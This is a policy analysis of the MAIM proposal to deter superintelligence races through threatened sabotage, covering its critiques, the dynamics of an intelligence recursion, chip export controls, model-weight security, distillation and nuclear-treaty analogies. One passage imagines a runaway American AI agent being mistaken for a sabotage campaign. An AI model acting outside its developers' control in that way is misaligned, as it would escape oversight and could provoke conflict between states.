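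Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids and that each would succeed if left alone. An intelligence service that flags 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects would raise 140 alarms, 45 of them correct. A flagged project would have about a 32 percent chance of being a real bid, just above the 31 percent threshold for an attack in the first example. A government that followed the formula would therefore attack every flagged project, and about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

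Hendrycks and Khoja accept that misjudgements make conflict more likely. They argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and transparency would reduce it. They are right that frightened governments could misread each other anyway, but a policy that ties sabotage to intelligence estimates makes a wrong estimate more likely to lead to an attack.

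If inspections cut the share of harmless projects wrongly flagged from 10 percent to 2 percent, false alarms would fall from 95 to 19, and about 70 percent of all alarms would be correct.

Without inspectors, governments would have to rely on spies. AI Frontiers notes that an operation that warns a government of its rival's progress could also steal the rival's methods. A laboratory that discovered the spying would have good reason to tighten its security, which would leave the spying government less certain about the laboratory's next project.

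### Computing that survives an attack

Sabotage may only delay a project. The computer worm Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack to destroy industrial equipment, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Suppose an AI project is a year from completion, its speed is proportional to its number of working chips, and its owner can't replace lost chips. Losing 11 percent of the chips would add about six weeks, losing half would add a year, and losing 90 percent would add nine years.

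In the war games Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects usually slowed down but continued. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether, though he admitted that the sample was small.

There may also be too many targets. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND researchers' judgement that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites or put data centres underground.

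Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection would take a lot of time and effort and divert money from the AI race. Their point is strongest for the next few years, while the leading companies still train their models in enormous data centers. But the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to scatter or bury their chips, which could eventually make sabotage impossible.

### Progress too fast to interrupt

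An intelligence recursion might finish before anyone could stop it. MIRI's essay calls a recursion about as late a trigger for sabotage as a government could choose. Spies would have to notice that it had begun and their government would have to decide what to do, possibly within weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If a recursion turned out to be faster, they would use their plan's monitoring to enforce an earlier red line.

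The essay also recommends drawing a line earlier, such as at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are much easier to see, but a threat to attack them is harder to believe. Most big data centres run ordinary services, so the chance, q, that any one of them would bring its owner dominance is small. If q is 0.05, the gain from attacking in the first example is 4 and the loss is still 25.

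A treaty could change that calculation. If both countries had agreed to register every large data centre, an unregistered one would look far more suspicious, because an honest government would have little reason to hide it. That would raise the estimate of q and make the threat of sabotage more credible. Deterrence at an early red line may therefore require an agreement first.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

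The United States could deter Chinese sabotage by threatening severe punishment. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the table above, raising the chance of war from 10 to 20 percent increases the necessary q from 0.31 to 0.56.

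The RAND researchers worry most about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments are constantly on edge, examining each other's projects for signs of danger. AI Frontiers describes how this could escalate. A government that expected an attack on its project might attack first, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack even sooner. An accident could also start the escalation, if Beijing mistook a runaway American AI agent for the start of a sabotage campaign.

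Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states would come into conflict over superintelligence anyway. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder gives governments options short of war, and a government can use an early attack to warn the other side that it has gone too far. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves.

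Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. A hidden attack can delay a project, but if the victim blames a software fault, it has received no warning. To warn the victim, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely.

Nuclear powers do not always retaliate with nuclear weapons when attacked. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at several air bases, and Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. But the two countries were already at war. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, that would be the first direct strike of a new conflict, so the response would be harder to predict.

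### Preventing a capability instead of punishing an attack

Under MAD, each country could build nuclear weapons but knew that using them would bring ruin. MAIM would instead stop a rival from acquiring a capability. In this respect it resembles the strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM | Strikes on Iraq and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason to act** | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance | A programme that might produce a bomb |
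| **Purpose** | Punish the attacker | Stop or delay the project | Stop or delay the programme |
| **What a government must judge** | Who attacked | How dangerous the project is | How close the bomb is |
| **Could the target respond with nuclear weapons?** | Yes | Yes, if it is the United States or China | No |

Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD because it depends on attacking first. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation, so neither had much to gain by attacking first, and this helped prevent war between them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful. They say the original paper used MAD only as a teaching aid, and that the proper comparison is with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

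That comparison gives their argument mixed support, because strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran did real damage but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq then built up a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, causing severe damage. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

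Neither country had nuclear weapons. A closer precedent for a confrontation with Beijing is the US decision not to attack China in 1964. President Kennedy had wanted to prevent China from getting the bomb, and during the test ban talks of July 1963 he instructed his envoy Harriman to find out whether Moscow would help. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and it would have far more to fear from attacking China today.

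### What Beijing believes

MAIM works only if Chinese leaders see American superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that China's security analysts understand the stakes as well as America's do. They add that preparing attacks on American data centres is already the job of China's spies and hackers, who would hardly need a theory of superintelligence to do it.

Mazarr reads the evidence differently, saying that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the lack of interest in runaway AI that the Chinese delegation showed at the Geneva talks.

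If these accounts are right, Beijing would currently put q close to zero and have no reason to threaten an attack, so American companies would face little Chinese pressure to hold back. Deterrence would be one-sided, because Washington would be both more worried about superintelligence and more likely to reach it first.

Chinese opinion could change quickly if an American laboratory announced a breakthrough. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want to make China more aware of the danger. That would be risky for an American official to try, because China could respond by racing harder if it believed superintelligence was near.

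### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its power grids, networks and public services for AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control.

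In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a step short of superintelligence. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when each superpower built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, which gave its rival less reason to launch one.

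Resilience is safer than MAIM if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual. If he is wrong, a country with a hardened industry could race to dominance with less fear of interruption. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. A promise not to attack would also be only a declared norm, and a frightened government might break it.

Mazarr would have the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. MAIM, by contrast, favours large, visible data centres that a rival could attack, and those are also the easiest to inspect.

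### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to give governments some years to agree on something more stable. A government could start with its own spies and cyber forces, then use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that helped it judge rival projects more accurately. It could also enforce the eventual agreement by disabling any project that broke the rules.

MIRI's essay objects that this is circular. A government cannot credibly threaten a project for crossing a line if it cannot detect the crossing, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it do so. It could avoid this problem by threatening something visible, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis calls this unprecedented and says states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

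Iran is a partial precedent for MAIM. It accepted detailed inspections in 2015 after years of sanctions, the Stuxnet attack and Israeli threats of air strikes, but it also gained relief from the sanctions, so the threats may not have been decisive. Osirak is a worse precedent, because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor there even though IAEA inspectors had been visiting the site. A government may therefore doubt that opening its data centres to inspectors would protect them from attack.

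The missile treaty of 1987 offered more reassurance than MAIM does. When the Soviet Union admitted American inspectors, the United States also gave up the missiles the Soviets feared most. Under MAIM, the threat of attack remains after inspectors arrive, because each country must keep its data centres vulnerable. Threats can lead a government to accept inspections only if it believes that complying will make an attack less likely.

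In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered. The exchanges have continued through several military crises. An AI agreement could similarly ban sabotage of registered data centres that passed inspection, but not of secret ones. The India-Pakistan agreement has no inspectors, however, so each government must rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other's list is complete.

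## Nonproliferation through chip controls and model security

Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom treaties and threats of sabotage do little to restrain. The United States already controls chip exports, but mainly to stay ahead of China. These two aims can conflict, because export controls that slow Chinese companies may make Beijing less willing to help keep dangerous models from terrorists.

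### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a licensing scheme that would require sellers to identify the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and would watch old chips being scrapped.

Timing signals between a chip and computers in known places could also help to verify the chip's location, because the delay limits how far it can be from each computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. A smuggler could not make a chip seem closer than it is, because a reply can be delayed but not sped up. Several such measurements could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A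 chip in the wrong country could then shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

Chip records don't help once somebody has copied a finished model. DeepSeek-V3's weights are 671 billion numbers, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. A thief with a model's weights could skip training and remove the developer's safeguards. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers, and Meta could not get them back.

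Companies can restrict access to model weights, vet the people who have it and limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days to leave, which gives guards time to notice. An insider who copied the weights onto a drive could avoid that limit. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack model weights and judged that no company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

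Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask companies to secure their models against a superpower, but they do want protection against employees who would leak a model on principle. Keeping out a superpower could take years and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

Safeguards against misuse apply to people who use a model through its developer. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and checks customers' identities, so that a virologist can get help that an anonymous user cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues would also require government tests and make developers partly liable for serious misuse, but none of these measures restrict someone who has the model's weights.

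### What Washington restricts today

The main US chip controls date from October 2022 and are aimed at China. They rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. On 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips score about 15,800. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

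In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell China chips that score below 21,000 for processing performance case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lets an exporter send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

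The rule of 16 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier controls applied to shipments, so a company that could not buy Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s.

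The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that linked data centres count together and that operators already providing remote access have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless the user is an American company and the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with an exception for approved companies.

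The threshold still allows large training runs. At a realistic speed, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 39 days, and about 9 × 10²⁴ in a year, three times what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing time fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales.

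Congress wants to restrict the machines that make chips as well. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits onto silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, that would also find it very hard to get parts and repairs. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match these rules before Washington tried to impose them on Dutch and Japanese companies. Those companies may still repair advanced machines in Chinese factories, while American ones may not, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

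By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that this makes all three much more likely to become law, though Congress had not yet passed the package.

| Measure | Main target | Effect on the other aim |
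|---|---|---|
| Licences for H200 sales | China | Little, because terrorists need few chips |
| November rule on rented chips | China | Customer checks could also expose criminals |
| MATCH Act | China | Could make Beijing less willing to cooperate |
| Tracking of exported chips | Smugglers supplying either | Serves both |
| Security for model weights | Rogue actors | Makes theft by China somewhat harder |
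| Misuse safeguards | Rogue actors | Customer checks make copying by rivals harder |

### How much gets through

Smuggling is the hardest leak to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, of helping to divert chips to China. Megaspeed, which bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, denies this.

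Renting has been legal and is probably larger. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the November rule cut off all of it, and the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, better methods would take about three months to make up for losing a quarter and about four and a half months to make up for losing a third. The rule would leave Chinese companies behind where they would otherwise have been, but it would not stop them.

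China's own chip production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading AI chip in 2026. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". China has no proven replacement in mass production for the lithography machines that the MATCH Act would ban.

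Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its chips or weights by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so each could pass for a busy customer. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), they totaled 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale can't replace ordinary training, but a model may learn much more from good answers to hard questions than from the same amount of web text.

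Chip controls have still hindered Chinese developers somewhat. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. But a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to import. He made the claim in a social media post, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, the controls are doing a poor job of keeping these chips from the companies Washington most wants to slow.

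### Models that anyone can download

Terrorists do not need to smuggle chips or steal weights if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous enough model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is an average across many abilities, so the gap may be wider or narrower for designing viruses or breaking into networks.

A small group could afford to run such a model. Eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, more than DeepSeek-V3's weights need. If they rent for about $3 an hour each, the group would pay about $24 an hour. Eight chips are also too few to appear on the register that Scher and colleagues propose. Chip controls therefore work better against a state that wants to train a leading model than against a terrorist who wants to use an existing one, although Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them against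 rogue actors.

Governments could still keep a few things from rogue actors. They could withhold the newest closed models for a few months, long enough for banks and power companies to repair software flaws that those models can find. That delay would help much less against a new virus, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer. Cloud companies could check customers who wanted to run thousands of copies of a model at once. A group with expert instructions for making a pathogen would still need materials and a laboratory, so companies that make DNA to order could refuse suspicious customers.

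Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The ban would have to be in place before the first such model is released, and governments would need to agree on a capability test that accounts for further training by others.

### Why Beijing would have to take part

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing's cooperation could keep dangerous models from terrorists for much longer. If American companies withheld a model and a Chinese company released a similar one four months later, terrorists would have to wait only those four months. If both countries withheld such models, terrorists would have to wait for developers elsewhere to catch up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take perhaps a couple of years.

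The United States cannot get the same result alone. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open-weight models. A ban might keep American companies from using the models, but a terrorist in another country could still download them. China already regulates AI services offered to its public, so it has agencies that could review a model before release.

China has mixed incentives to restrict open models. A virus designed with AI would threaten Chinese cities too, and few governments want criminals to have better hacking tools. But open models also win Chinese companies users and influence abroad. American chip controls may encourage open releases, because a company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still let them run its model on their own machines. If so, controls aimed at China are making it harder to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

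Hendrycks and colleagues think Washington could encourage China to secure its chips by first treating its own like nuclear material. They cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. Russia needed the money, and the United States was not trying to hold back Russia's nuclear industry. China does not need such help, and it has heard American officials describe chip controls as a way to stay ahead of it.

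Washington would also have to accept any limit it asked of Beijing. American companies release open-weight models too, and the November rule abolished the American licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced that requirement, which dated from the Biden administration and exempted open-weight models, but without it Washington has no specific export control on weights that it could ask Beijing to copy.

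### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for rivals jointly keeping a technology from others is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice.

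Safeguards work much like a bank audit. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

IAEA inspectors look above all for a missing "significant quantity" of nuclear material, about enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Measurement errors limit this method at the largest plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991.

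The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were arming opposite sides in the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union first wanted the United States to drop a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, fearing it would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. In August 1967, after the United States had dropped the plan, the two governments submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

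The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating after the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and both superpowers joined a group of suppliers that agreed on common export rules. In 1977 Soviet intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviets told the Americans, whose satellites confirmed the finding, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa built six bombs anyway, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

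In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one reason the number stayed low, and another is that American and Soviet protection gave many allies less need for a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later.

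### Where the bargain fits AI

Inspectors could account for chips more exactly than for plutonium, because each chip has a serial number and is either present or missing. A data centre that started the year with 100,000 H100s, received 20,000 and shipped 5,000 should end it with 115,000. If inspectors counted 114,900, somebody would have to explain the missing 100. Those 100 chips would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

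| Nuclear bargain | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Most states give up the bomb | Most states give up training the most advanced models | No clear line separates those models from the rest |
| They get peaceful nuclear technology | They get computing time and access to safe models | The same model can serve peaceful and harmful ends |
| Inspectors account for nuclear material | Inspectors account for chips | Anyone can copy weights, and no count would show it |
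| The nuclear powers promise to seek disarmament | The United States and China accept limits too | Neither has offered any |

A promise to share peaceful technology could work well for AI. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies but usually took back the used fuel, which contained plutonium. The United States and China could similarly let other countries use their models through monitored data centres while keeping the weights at home. Those countries would get medical research and software without being able to remove the safeguards. However, they would depend on a foreign government that could cut off their access.

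The most serious problem with comparing AI to nuclear nonproliferation is that model weights can be copied. A state that wants a bomb needs a few kilograms of material that is hard to make and cannot be copied. Weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. AI safeguards would also have to cover companies and individuals, while nuclear safeguards mostly deal with governments.

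India's objection to a fixed list of privileged powers would be stronger against an AI treaty. The nuclear treaty's list includes only states that exploded a device before 1967. A similar cutoff for AI would exclude countries that expect to train advanced models cheaply within a few years. Those countries would probably demand firmer limits on the United States and China than a promise to negotiate.

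The superpowers' nuclear arsenals kept growing for years after they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar AI agreement aimed only at terrorists and other states could likewise succeed while the United States and China raced towards superintelligence. The two countries would find it easier to accept because neither would have to open its leading laboratories to inspection, but it would not reduce the danger from those laboratories.

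### Chips as something to trade

The United States could offer to relax its export controls on China if China admitted inspectors. The best evidence that such a trade might work comes from autumn 2025. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted businesses. China responded in October with controls on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and weapons. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Its rules covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology.

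Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and both sides shelved the measures. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. Beijing did make a concession to get the American control suspended, but it gave up only its own new restriction, so each side was back about where it had started.

Other signs suggest that Beijing wants relief from export controls. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese AI companies tried to secure overseas computing capacity before the November rule. According to The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that stopping the spiral of new export controls was very important for China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line".

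Beijing has been much less interested in the chips it can already buy. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Huawei planned to make about as many of its own leading chip all year. Linked together, the H200s could repeat the training run of Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, in about 24 days. Chinese companies bought some, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from chips of that generation in China in one quarter. But Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports.

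Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A government that turns away chips to protect its own industry will not trade access to its data centres for more of them. It might trade that access for chipmaking machines, but Washington would be more reluctant to sell those because doing so would permanently reduce its leverage.

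Chip controls also support the Chinese belief that American talk of safety is a way to hold China down. Beijing denounced the three congressional bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council directed the writing of that rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in the AI talks. Chinese officials who hear him propose cooperation on safety know that his department helped cut off their companies' access to rented chips.

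Secret tracking adds to the distrust. The Tech Portal says American authorities reportedly hid trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Location features could help inspectors under a treaty, but Beijing is unlikely to trust them if it first encountered the same technology as an American spying tool.

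Chip controls can give Washington leverage while also making China less willing to accept limits. Their value in a negotiation depends on whether Beijing believes it can get them lifted. Neither government has published an offer to relax a particular control in return for a particular inspection. Without such an offer, Chinese leaders have good reason to treat the controls as permanent and spend money on replacements.

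Congress may soon make it harder for Trump to offer Beijing relief from the chip controls it seems to dislike most. ChinaTalk notes that no president could remove the MATCH Act's restrictions alone, so if the act passes, he would lose the power to bargain them away. The new Congress is unlikely to return that power. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support in both parties for stricter controls.

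Rented computing would be easier to trade than chips or machines, because access to a data centre in Malaysia can end the day Beijing expels inspectors, while Washington can't take back chips that are already in China. The November rule already lets the Commerce Department decide case by case, so the department could license a Chinese company to rent more than 750 chips if inspectors could confirm that no training run exceeded an agreed limit. Beijing would probably ask for the same right to check an American company's training, and Washington would then have to decide whether what it learned from inspections was worth granting that access.
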